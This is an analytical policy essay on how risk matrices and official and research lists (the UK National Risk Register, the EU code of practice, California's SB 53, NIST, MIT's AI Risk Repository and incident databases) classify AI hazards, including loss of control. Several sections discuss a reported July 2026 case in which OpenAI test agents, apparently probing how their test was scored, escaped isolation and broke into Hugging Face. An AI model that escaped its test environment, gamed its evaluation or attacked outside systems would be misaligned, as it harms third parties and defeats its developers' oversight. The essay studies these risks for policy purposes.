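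Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They took most of the frequencies from Canadian blood donors between 1987 and 1996 and judged severity by the British health service's criteria. Likelihood and severity were strongly negatively correlated (-0.81), so the data met Cox's condition, but the matrix still put the real infections in the right order. To produce an error, they fitted a curve to the data and generated four artificial hazards from it. The matrix rated two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, as medium, and a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 as low.

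The researchers concluded that the problem was real but limited, and that a matrix should inform organisations' decisions but not dictate them. The test covered only twelve infections, none rated high or very high, so it shows little about how a matrix handles the greatest dangers. It did confirm Cox's complaint about range, because the largest risk rated low was 1,000 times the smallest risk with that rating.

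The British register does not clearly meet the condition for Cox's worst result. On the 2026 matrix, entries with a "significant" impact have an average likelihood score of about 3.2, compared with 2.8 for "moderate" entries and 2.9 for "limited" ones. Catastrophic entries vary in likelihood. The government calls a national power failure unlikely but gives a pandemic a score of four. But the register omits everyday harms, which hides much of the usual tendency for small harms to be more common than large ones. A single AI matrix that included both routine fraud and human extinction would probably be much closer to Cox's example.

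### How far the replies succeed

The government's main defence is that the register helps it plan for the effects many emergencies share. If several scenarios could each produce 400 casualties, hospitals need beds for 400 people whichever happens first. Planners can get that number from the scenarios without ranking a flood against a train crash, so the errors Cox identified matter little for this purpose.

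But officials also use the matrix to set priorities. Under the older guide, risks in the red part of the grid were likely to need a specific plan, while common plans could cover much of the rest. The 2026 guide says standard scales let businesses compare threats "accurately" and prioritise their actions, and it lists the most significant risks by likelihood and impact. The BCI therefore told its members that water failure and a pandemic were the most severe risks facing the country. At the local level, Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) goes further, using the national likelihood bands and dividing its cells into low, moderate, severe and critical.

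Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, acknowledges Cox's objections but argues that matrices help keep a workshop on track, present complicated information concisely, and provoke discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. This is a fair defence for workshop participants, but a member of the public who reads the finished register sees the rating without having heard the discussion.

Logarithmic bands are a better answer to Cox. On logarithmic axes, his curve of equal risk becomes a straight diagonal line. It still cuts through cells, but in every cell with upper and lower limits, the highest number of expected deaths is now 25 times the lowest. If hazards are spread evenly over the logarithmic scale within their cells, a hazard would be a smaller risk than one in the cell directly below it in only about 1 comparison in 24. The matrix would never misrank two hazards if one were two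 rows above the other in the same column, or one step higher on both scales.

The calculation depends on closed bands, so it does not apply at the top of the impact scale. It also does not help compare a more likely hazard with a more harmful one, because the matrix has no rule for choosing between them.

The register also reports uncertainty. Officials rate their confidence in each score, considering the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the result. On each entry's page, lines extend from the plotted point to show the range. For the new entry on a digital outage, the likelihood runs from 1% to over 25% and the impact from moderate to catastrophic, which covers nine of the 25 cells. The summary matrix in the 2026 guide shows the same entry as a number in one cell.

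The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which drew on the Academy's review of the British method, argues that a matrix is meaningful only if its designers clearly define the uncertainty on each axis. The lines partly do this, but they cannot correct errors in the scales themselves, such as the different time periods for attacks and accidents.

Risk matrices also make it hard to check whether a score was right. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) describes this lack of objective evaluation as a general weakness of matrices in public warnings, and proposes warnings based on probabilistic forecasts instead. Forecasters who issue frequent warnings can compare them with what follows. But a department that gives a disaster a 10% chance in five years expects no disaster nine times out of ten, so five years without one is almost no evidence for or against its estimate. Officials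 could learn more by adding up the likelihoods of all the entries and comparing the total with the number of scenarios that occurred.

Risk matrices are particularly poorly suited to adding up risks. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard's warning that no number of low risks can be treated as equal to a medium one. This matters for AI because the British system spreads AI's effects across many entries. If twelve kinds of cyber attack each had a 6% chance over two years, and better AI tools tripled each chance to 18%, the expected number of these attacks would rise from fewer than one to more than two, but every entry would still have a likelihood score of four.

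## Where frontier AI appears in official lists

The UK's National Risk Register has mentioned AI since at least 2023 but has never scored it as a separate risk. Several other official lists do have categories for AI, though they differ in which dangers they include. For example, loss of control is one of four risks that the European Union tells developers to assess, but it is not among the twelve listed by American standards officials.

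### AI in the British registers

The foreword to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* mentions AI in one sentence, without naming a specific risk. The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers AI in much more detail over four pages, but eight of the AI entry's 14 references date from 2023 or earlier. The UK Government calls the analysis a snapshot and plans a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until July 2029. Readers may therefore have to rely for four years on an account of AI that was already partly two years old when it was published. The countermeasures in the analysis are only examples and "may not represent current government policy".

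The analysis offers organisations an exercise instead of scores. Staff choose several chronic risks and write short scenarios in which the risks combine. They then work out the consequences over up to twenty years and decide what to change now. In the sample scenario, criminals use AI to design more harmful ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), firms try to hire more cyber defence specialists, and a skills shortage leaves many firms exposed. A company could learn a good deal from this exercise, but it would not help a minister decide whether AI or flooding deserves more money, which is the kind of comparison a scored register is supposed to allow.

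The next register came out on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), a press release, counts seven new risks. Together with the official guide, however, it describes eight:

- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on police systems
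- a "digital resilience failure", based on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024
- interference in democratic processes
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas network

The government may have counted one of these as a revision of an older entry. It also dropped its entry on the disruption of Russian gas supplies, because Britain now depends less on them.

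None of the eight is about AI itself, but AI is part of the reason for several. The Cabinet Office links the three new cyber attacks to AI rapidly becoming more sophisticated and widespread. In Infosecurity Magazine's description of the data infrastructure scenario, attackers get into one or more British data centres and take customer records and intellectual property. The centres could recover within days or weeks, but restoring the information could take years. An attack on police systems could compromise investigations and put officers at risk. The entry on democratic interference includes a worsening of "the online information space", which could cover false images and recordings made with AI.

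All three cyber attacks have a likelihood of 5 to 25% and a "moderate" impact. Infosecurity Magazine labels this likelihood "highly unlikely". In its official guide, the UK Government calls the same band "High" when it discusses a pandemic. Both labels follow the register's conventions, but a reader who sees only one may badly misjudge how worried the government is.

The UK government still classes AI itself as a chronic risk, so the 2026 register has no scored entry for it. Officials monitor how AI affects the other entries. On the day the register came out, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) described "large, overlapping risks to the UK's economy, jobs, and social trust" from AI and other new technology. Its examples were cyber attacks on business supply chains and convincing fake videos that could divide communities.

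There is a good argument for spreading AI across the register in this way. If a criminal gang uses AI to attack a water company, the people who understand pumps and treatment works should be in charge of planning, and they need to prepare for a loss of water whatever tools the gang used. The approach works less well when the danger starts with the AI system itself. No existing entry obviously covers a system that escapes its developer's control, and the four pages on AI don't mention this possibility.

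### The unpublished AI Risk Register

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has an AI Risk Register, which includes loss of control. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the next National Risk Register would also include loss-of-control scenarios, Jarvis did not commit either way and pointed to the department's register, which covers AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. The government published the new National Risk Register less than five months later and announced no loss-of-control scenario among its additions.

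The AI Risk Register dates from 2023. In a written answer of September 2024, Feryal Clark, then a minister in the science department, said that a team called the Central AI Risk Function had been set up in autumn 2023 to identify, assess and prepare for risks from AI. The team includes policymakers and AI experts. According to a February 2024 answer by Clark's predecessor, Saqib Bhatti, it monitors each risk on the register and finds an owner for it in government. The science department handles countermeasures that cut across several fields. Assigning owners makes the document a full risk register, unlike the published analysis of AI as a chronic risk.

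After Bhatti's answer, an MP asked how many risks the department had identified and how many were on the register. In a reply reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2024), a minister gave no number but said that publication of the register would "commence from Spring 2024".

The government does not appear to have started publishing the register. A general election in July 2024 brought in a new government, and Clark did not mention publication when she described the register two months later. Jarvis set out its scope in 2026 but did not refer MPs to a public version. The public therefore knows that the register exists, roughly what it covers and who maintains it, but not how many entries it has or whether they have scores.

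In February 2026, another MP asked how the science department defines loss of control and whether other departments use the same definition. The minister Kanishka Narayan gave no definition, which shows how little outsiders can infer about the loss-of-control scenarios. He said that models may behave in unforeseen ways and that many experts take the possibility of losing control of them seriously. He also described research at the AI Security Institute and a programme that will distribute up to £27 million for work on making AI follow human goals. Asked in a further question whether current risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, Narayan described the institute's role in making such work more rigorous but did not assess the modelling.

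The government may well have reasons to withhold parts of the register. A detailed scenario about weapons or defence systems could help an attacker, and companies may share information only in confidence. These reasons hardly apply to a definition or a list of headings. The European Union has published both, so outside experts can now debate whether its headings are right.

### The European Union's four risks

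The EU's code of practice explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks arising from what such models can do. A model is presumed to be among the most capable if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act binds developers whether or not they sign.

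Four systemic risks are specified in the code, and every signatory must assess all of them:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:* a model might make attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- *Loss of control:* people might lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence:* a model might enable large and sophisticated cyber attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
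- *Harmful manipulation:* a model might help somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as serious harm to public health or to fundamental rights. The fixed list is short because each item commits a company to a full process of testing, analysis and safeguards. Each item also has to be something a developer can investigate in its own model. A developer can test whether its model gives expert help with a dangerous virus, but not whether an economy will lose jobs once thousands of firms have adopted many different models.

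The EU code places the burden of proof differently from the British system. A British department must provide evidence that a hazard is credible before the hazard can be added to the national assessment. Under the EU code, a company must assess the four specified risks even if no model has yet caused a disaster of that kind, and it needs evidence before it can conclude that the risk from its own model is acceptable. This suits new technologies, but it also means that the drafters had to choose the four risks by judging what might happen, because they could not rely mainly on past cases.

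### California's numerical threshold

California's legislators chose to define catastrophe with numbers. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents to the state. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

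- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The British register also uses the word "catastrophic", but for something much larger. On the scale published in 2025, 51 deaths or a loss of $1 billion (about £750 million) would each score three out of five, or "moderate". Fifty-one serious injuries with no deaths would score two, or "limited". The top band, "catastrophic", starts above 1,000 deaths or at tens of billions of pounds in losses. A newspaper reader who learns that officials in both places are worried about "catastrophic" risks could easily assume they mean similar events.

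The two definitions serve different purposes. British planners want to separate the few emergencies that would overwhelm the country from the many that local services could handle. California's legislators had to tell companies when a duty applies, and a court may have to decide whether a company broke the law. A vague phrase such as "severe harm to society" would leave companies unsure what to report. The exact threshold avoids this problem but leaves out some large harms. A model that contributed to 40 deaths in each of ten separate incidents would not meet the definition, because the law counts the harm from each incident separately. The definition also excludes job losses and the gradual spread of false information, however large they become.

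### Lists without legal duties

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has a much broader list. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) covers systems that produce text, images and other content, and sets out twelve risks:

| Kind of concern | Risks in the NIST profile |
|---|---|
| Weapons and security | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; information security |
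| What a system produces | false statements made with confidence ("confabulation"); dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive content; damage to the reliability of public information |
| People's rights | data privacy; harmful bias; intellectual property |
| How people build and use systems | problems in how people and AI work together; weaknesses in components from other suppliers |
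| Surroundings | environmental impacts |

The grouping in the left-hand column is not NIST's own. The agency intends the profile for any organisation that builds or uses generative AI, from a model developer to a hospital with a chatbot. The profile suggests more than 200 actions, all voluntary. The list can be long because organisations can skip whatever is irrelevant to them. Confabulation matters a great deal to a hospital, but a single false answer is far from a national emergency and would not work as a legal definition of catastrophe.

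NIST left loss of control out of the profile because it included only risks that already had empirical evidence in 2024, and set aside speculative risks from more advanced systems. This rule spares users long warnings about things that may never happen. But the list can become outdated, since a risk that was speculative in 2024 may have produced real cases two years later. Readers also can't tell from the list which risks NIST considered and excluded.

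The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) has no legal force either, but it discusses uncertain dangers at length. More than 100 experts contributed to the 221-page report, which is mainly for policymakers. It groups hazards into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on employment. Loss of control is listed among the malfunctions. Because the report is written in prose, it can say that experts disagree widely about how likely this is, whereas a legislator can't put that disagreement into a definition and a British risk owner eventually has to choose a band. The report leaves governments to decide how much disagreement is too much to act on.

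US law requires an annual account of threats to the country, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) concentrates on the most serious threats, mainly over the coming year, and draws on the collective judgement of the intelligence agencies. It gives AI its own heading, next to quantum computing. The British documents treat AI as a slow, long-term problem, while the American one treats it as a concern for the next twelve months. The two classifications are compatible, because AI can change an economy over decades and also help an attacker now. But the difference shows that the British label "chronic" reflects how officials chose to assess AI at least as much as it reflects the technology itself.

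AI companies keep lists of dangerous capabilities and set levels at which they must add safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three capabilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and the "Critical" level if it could open up new ones. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, far more than California's threshold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies. Each company usually chooses its own thresholds and does much of the testing, and it can rewrite its policy.

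### The break-in at Hugging Face

An attack in July 2026 tested all these categories. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and took steps to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been undergoing a test of their cyber skills, and no one is known to have told them to attack the company.

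METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

The new British register came out the day after the attack ended and six days before OpenAI connected its agents with it, so officials could not have taken the case into account. Some of the other lists, all of them older, already had a category that more or less fitted:

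| List | Closest category | Problem with the fit |
|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register | Cyber attack; digital resilience failure | An attack needs a hostile actor, and the outage scenario is based on a technical failure |
| *Chronic Risks Analysis* | AI; cyber attack | The AI entry covers people who misuse AI and omits loss of control |
| AI Risk Register | Loss of control | The scenarios are unpublished |
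| EU code | Loss of control; cyber offence | OpenAI was able to contain the agents once it had identified them |
| NIST profile | Information security | The category mainly concerns people who attack with AI or attack AI systems |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Cyber attacks; loss of control | One is a form of malicious use and the other a malfunction, and the event had features of both |
| SB 53 | Cyber attack without human oversight; evading control | The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |

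The EU code fits the case best. Its definition of loss of control includes a failure to direct a model reliably, and OpenAI failed to do that for several days. A stricter definition, requiring that people cannot readily regain control, would exclude the case. The missing British definition matters because its wording would determine whether the Hugging Face attack was an example of a risk that the science department already tracks or a lesser event that pointed towards it.

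California's SB 53 describes the agents' conduct most precisely. It covers cyber attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, regardless of anyone's intent. Its numerical threshold excludes attacks that injure few people and cause less than a billion dollars in damage, however many agents take part. A smaller attack could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because the law covers harm that a developer can foresee as well as harm that has happened. The law also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether a test of cyber skills is such a test.

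The British register leaves out the event partly for the sound reason that a break-in at one foreign company would not have a substantial national impact on the UK. But the same kind of failure could affect something more important, such as a water company's control systems. Planners would then face much the same emergency as after a criminal attack, and the existing water scenario would help them respond.

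It would help much less with prevention. Police and intelligence agencies can try to stop a criminal gang, and the water company can improve its defences. To prevent an accidental attack by AI agents, someone also has to make sure the developer's tests are properly sealed off and its staff notice quickly when an agent leaves them. AI developers and the science department are responsible for these measures, but the owner of the water entry is probably the department that deals with water. When the government groups hazards by their consequences, it can overlook who is able to stop them, a complaint the Covid-19 Inquiry also made about pandemic planning.

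### Why neither likelihood method fits

If British officials decided to add "cyber attack by an AI system without a malicious user" to their list, they would have to choose whether to score its likelihood with the method for malicious risks or the method for all other risks.

The method for malicious risks combines intent, capability and vulnerability into a likelihood. The agents were evidently capable and Hugging Face was vulnerable, but intent is hard to assess. If officials look for a person who wanted to harm the company, they will not find one, and the method will give a likelihood close to zero for something that has already happened. If they treat the agents as the attackers, they need to know what future agents will try to do. Intelligence officers can look for evidence of a gang's plans in its messages, purchases and past crimes. No such evidence exists for a model that has not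 been trained yet, and the aim METR described arose from the test itself.

Officials could use how a model tends to behave in laboratory tests as a partial substitute for intent. According to Narayan, the AI Security Institute studies the "propensity" of models to act against their developers' wishes, as well as the capabilities that would let them escape control. However, a model may behave differently in a real task than in a test, and the published British method has no step for turning such results into a percentage.

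The method for accidents and natural hazards avoids the question of intent, but it works best when the future resembles the past. Developers replace their models every few months, so the record of one model may be a poor guide to the next. Unlike a flood, an agent can also adapt. If it fails to reach its goal in one way, it may try another, as a burglar might. The government looks only two years ahead at malicious threats because they change quickly, and that reason applies equally to AI agents. If officials classed the event as an accident, however, they would have to estimate its likelihood over five years.

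The chance of an incident also depends on how many tests developers run. If one long test in 10,000 ended with agents breaking into an outside company, and developers ran 1,000 such tests a year, the chance of at least one break-in over two years would be 1 − 0.9999<sup>2,000</sup>, or about 18%, which scores four on the British scale. Over five years it would be about 39%, which scores five. If developers ran ten times as many tests, the two-year chance would rise to about 86%, even though each test was as safe as before.

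The figures are invented, but a real estimate would also depend on how many such tests developers run and how often the safeguards fail. A department can look up rainfall and river levels in public records, but it would have to ask the developers for their test counts and failure rates.

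## How researchers compile lists of AI hazards

Researchers need much less to list a hazard than British officials, who must have evidence, a scenario and a responsible department. Researchers' lists can therefore be longer and include dangers that no government has accepted. Some researchers collect what other people have written, some record past events, and some work out step by step how a hazard could lead to harm. The AI Risk Repository at MIT is the largest collection of other people's lists, and Slattery and colleagues describe their method in enough detail for outsiders to check it.

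### Searching for frameworks

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven websites that host papers before peer review. They looked for documents that combined a term for AI with "framework", "taxonomy" or "review" and with "risk", "harm" or "hazard". They also found documents through citations and experts, for a total of 17,288 records.

A document qualified only if it proposed its own classification of risks from AI across several industries and places. The team rejected documents that covered a single category of risk or a single product, and those that only discussed other people's classifications. They also excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries and anything not in English. They had registered their plan in advance, but added the rule against single-category documents later to keep the results relevant.

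Two researchers screened the records with software that learned from their decisions and moved the records most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. They stopped once they had seen 50 irrelevant records in a row and met some other conditions, which left 9,343 records unread. With this rule, the team nearly missed one of four key papers they had said the search should find. It was still several thousand places down the list until they switched to a different machine-learning model, which put it among its first two suggestions. This was a sensible fix, but it worked only because they already knew about the paper, and they had no similar check for relevant documents they didn't know about.

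The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Fewer than half of these, 21, came from the keyword search of databases, while 13 came from citations and nine from experts. Experts and members of the public have since recommended more documents. The team accepted 22 of the 44 it received up to March 2025, but only nine of the next 78. The acceptance rate may have fallen because few general frameworks remain to be found, or because people now recommend more unsuitable documents.

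The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives approximate figures for each release:

| Release | Frameworks added | Risk categories added |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 600 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 200 |

MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, gives the exact starting number as 777. The rounded additions come to more than the current total of 1,725, so they are only a rough guide. Even so, the last two releases each added nine frameworks, but one added about three times as many categories as the other, so the total depends heavily on how finely each author divides the subject.

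### Turning a framework into entries

Five researchers copied each framework's categories and sub-categories word for word, along with a description and a page number. A heading for privacy risks and a sub-heading for leaks of sensitive information could both become entries. Slattery and colleagues define an AI risk as the possibility of "an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. This definition requires no estimate of likelihood or severity, so most of the entries are, strictly speaking, hazards.

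The team then sorted the entries in two ways. Their Causal Taxonomy asks three questions about each one:

- *Entity:* does a human or an AI system cause the risk?
- *Intent:* is the harm an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- *Timing:* does the risk occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has the answer "other", for cases that are mixed or unclear. The Domain Taxonomy sorts entries by subject into seven domains, which contain 24 subdomains. This table gives each domain's share of the entries and the share of frameworks that mention it:

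| Domain | Example of a subdomain | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | unequal performance across groups | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | attacks on AI systems | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | false or misleading information | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | fraud and scams | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | overreliance | 7% | 52% |
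| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | competition between developers | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals | 26% | 78% |

The researchers adapted their causal taxonomy from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and their domain taxonomy from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. They tried each scheme on a batch of entries and revised it to accommodate those that did not fit. For example, Weidinger's six areas did not adequately cover systems that fail or pursue their own goals, so the team added the seventh domain. They also changed "actor" to "entity" after an expert objected that some AI systems are tools, like guns, rather than actors.

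Starting from an existing scheme is much faster than starting from nothing, but the scheme influences the result. A team that began with a military taxonomy might have given weapons a whole domain. Lethal autonomous weapons once had their own subdomain, but they now share one with cyber attacks, other weapons and mass harm.

### Coding one risk

Slattery and colleagues give the example of a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. Under their final rules, a coder would reason as follows:

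1. A person decides to write the fake news, so the entity is human.
2. Deceiving readers is what the person expects to achieve, so the intent is intentional.
3. The model is already in use, so the timing is post-deployment.
4. The subdomain "false or misleading information" covers only what an AI system produces inadvertently. The risk therefore belongs under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", in the domain of malicious actors.

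This combination of human, intentional and post-deployment is the most common in the repository, at 18% of entries. A small change to the description changes the codes. If a chatbot tells voters the wrong date for an election because its data is out of date, the entity is AI, the intent is unintentional and the subdomain is false information. If an author writes only that "AI may spread false news", the coder has to code intent as "other". The team followed each author's wording rather than guess what the author meant. This makes the coding more faithful to the frameworks, but the codes then describe how people write about a danger, which may differ from how it would come about.

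The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would be harder to code. The entity is clearly AI. The agents attacked while pursuing a goal, which suggests "intentional", but their developer did not expect them to attack. The timing is also hard to code. The coders took deployment to mean use by end users, so an attack during a developer's test counts as pre-deployment unless the same model was already on the market. Fewer than 2% of entries are coded as AI, intentional and pre-deployment, and only about 2% as AI, unintentional and pre-deployment. A company that used the repository to decide what to worry about would have found very little about an AI system doing damage before its release.

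The coder would also have to pick one subdomain. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" would fit, but so would "multi-agent risks", because hundreds of agents took part.

### What a count of mentions measures

The number of entries on a hazard does not measure how dangerous it is. Toxic content accounts for 8% of the entries, compared with 5% for cyber attacks, weapons and mass harm. More frameworks mention the second category (60%, against 33% for toxic content), but researchers who discuss toxic content tend to split it into many types. Competition between developers accounts for only about 1% of the entries, although the experts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's Delphi study put it among the five most severe risks.

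The share of frameworks is a better measure of attention, because an author cannot increase it by adding sub-headings. But it does not show independent agreement, because many authors did not reach their views separately. Three of the 74 frameworks have Weidinger as their first author, and Slattery and colleagues describe some of the risks in them as "near-identical". Those three make up a quarter of the twelve frameworks that mention AI working less well for some groups of people. The collection also contains literature reviews, so a hazard can enter once through the original framework and again through a review that summarises it.

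Copying a hazard from an older list can be reasonable, because the hazard may still be important. But an auditor who reads that 63% of frameworks mention discrimination learns only that the subject is well established, and still needs other evidence about how often AI systems discriminate and whom they harm.

#### Overlapping categories

Suppose a model can help design a dangerous virus. A coder could file this under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". If the author mentions a terrorist who uses the model, it also fits under cyber attacks, weapons and mass harm. If the developer released the model too early to beat a rival, it could also go under "competitive dynamics". The team assigned each entry to the single most relevant subdomain, although they acknowledge that many risks belong in several.

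The Domain Taxonomy is meant to sort risks by their effects, but some of its subdomains are causes. Competition and weak regulation, for example, harm people mainly by making other hazards more likely. This overlap matters little to a company using the 24 subdomains as a checklist, since considering a danger twice does little harm. It matters more to anyone adding up the risks, who may count the same harm twice.

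A single researcher coded each entry and discussed difficult ones with the team. Nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories. The team could not classify about one in seven entries under either taxonomy, usually because the original author gave too little detail or did not describe a risk.

In the paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyber attacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. These numbers are swapped on the repository's main web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* A reader who combines data from the two by number could mix data on scams with data on weapons of mass destruction.

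#### Hazards that nobody has listed

Pooling many lists corrects for what each one leaves out. The typical framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that in the 2024 release even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks.

Pooling frameworks cannot add a hazard that every author has missed. It is also slow to pick up hazards that only specialists discuss, because the inclusion rules favour broad frameworks. A detailed report on one failure in medical diagnosis would not qualify, even with strong evidence. None of the 23 subdomains in the first release covered dangers that arise when several AI systems interact. The team has since added a subdomain for these dangers, but they are still among the least often covered in the collection. This may be because they are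 unimportant, new, or outside the interests of people who write general frameworks in English.

### What the compilers say it is for

Slattery and colleagues left out scores and did not record how risks affect one another. The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes a guidance file for AI chatbots that answer questions about its work, and the same instructions would also help human readers. The file directs chatbots to the repository for questions about which risks exist, to the expert survey for questions about which matter most, and to a separate incident tracker for questions about observed harms.

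Some of the paper's proposed uses go further than the data allow. The researchers suggest that regulators could address the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions through training, and the 42% attributed to AI systems through technical standards. But these percentages are shares of entries in a database. If authors wrote twice as many sub-headings about human error next year, the human share would rise without strengthening the case for training. The researchers also claim that the mapping reveals "safe harbors" for innovation, where people understand the risks and can manage them, but the list lacks the likelihoods and severities needed to show this.

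The more modest proposals for using the repository are convincing. A design team can check whether each subdomain applies to its product, and an auditor can record which ones a company has considered. A researcher can find several definitions of the same hazard in an afternoon, with page numbers. These uses require a broad list with clear sources, which the repository provides.

### Catalogues of events

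Compilers of incident databases work from reported events rather than imagined ones, but they must decide what counts as an incident and how to find one. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, so an entry does not prove that an AI system was responsible. It relies on submissions, while the OECD's monitor uses software to search the news for possible cases. The OECD reserves "incident" for events that led to harm and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly have done so. A near miss can therefore be an incident in the AI Incident Database and a hazard in the OECD's monitor.

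The Loss of Control Observatory of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, focuses on AI systems that escape or resist human control. General databases are likely to miss much of this behaviour. If an AI agent ignores an instruction and its user quickly undoes the damage, there may be no victim and no news story, but the case could still be an early warning. Such cases are hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong file may have evaded its instructions or misunderstood them, and a short account from an annoyed user may not be enough to tell which.

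Researchers must also decide what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, could be one incident, or several if different agents broke into different systems. A faked phone call that costs one pensioner £500 is also one incident, so a total that includes both cases means very little. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker partly addresses this by recording the type and severity of the harm and who suffered it.

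#### Why the count goes up

The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and what share of the harm is reported. Suppose people use a chatbot 10 million times in a year, one use in 100,000 causes harm, and 5% of the harmful events reach the database. There will be 100 harmful events and five entries. The next year, use doubles, and greater interest from journalists raises the share reported to 10%. There will then be 200 harmful events and 20 entries.

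The database's count has quadrupled, although the amount of harm has only doubled and each use is as safe as before. Readers need the number of harmful events to tell whether AI is hurting more people, and the rate per use to tell whether the product has become more dangerous. The database alone provides neither figure, but companies could publish data on use, and researchers could survey the public regularly to estimate how much harm goes unreported.

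The number of recorded incidents can also stay flat while harm grows, because journalists lose interest in a type of fraud once it becomes routine, and victims may not know that AI was involved. Someone refused a loan, for example, rarely learns which part of the bank's software made the decision. Incident databases are therefore most persuasive as evidence that a kind of failure can happen, since a few well-documented cases are enough to show that.

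Some researchers build frameworks from incidents, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative then adds to the MIT repository. The December 2025 release includes one that Li and colleagues built from 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI and another that Stanley and Lettie built from 135 incidents with chatbots, alongside frameworks on catastrophes that have never occurred. Each category counts as one entry in the total of 1,725, whether it is based on dozens of real cases or on an author's speculation. Readers can look up the sources in the database.

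### Following the path from hazard to harm

Repository entries and news reports don't necessarily explain how a future disaster would unfold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) says that writers on catastrophic AI risk have often been vague about this. Chin examines six dangers, and chose three of them because the leading AI companies usually test for the relevant abilities: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; and a sudden loss of control. The other three are a gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict.

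Chin splits each danger into a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of the steps between them. For weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. He treats the model's knowledge as the hazard because people can use it for good or bad ends, such as medical research or an attack. He concedes that choosing where to start is partly subjective.

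Chin also describes each danger on seven dimensions, including who causes it, whether they mean to, whether the AI system does harm by succeeding or by failing, whether several agents interact, and whether small problems can set off larger ones. Each dimension points to possible countermeasures. For example, developers can check their customers' identities to make deliberate misuse harder, but this would do little about accidents. For dangers that involve several agents, he suggests mapping how the agents interact.

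In the attack on Hugging Face, the hazard was a model that could break into computer systems, the event was the agents' attack on an outside company, and the consequence was the breach. Unlike a single label such as "multi-agent risks", a flowchart of these steps would also show where the developer could have intervened, by isolating the test properly and by noticing sooner that the agents had left it.

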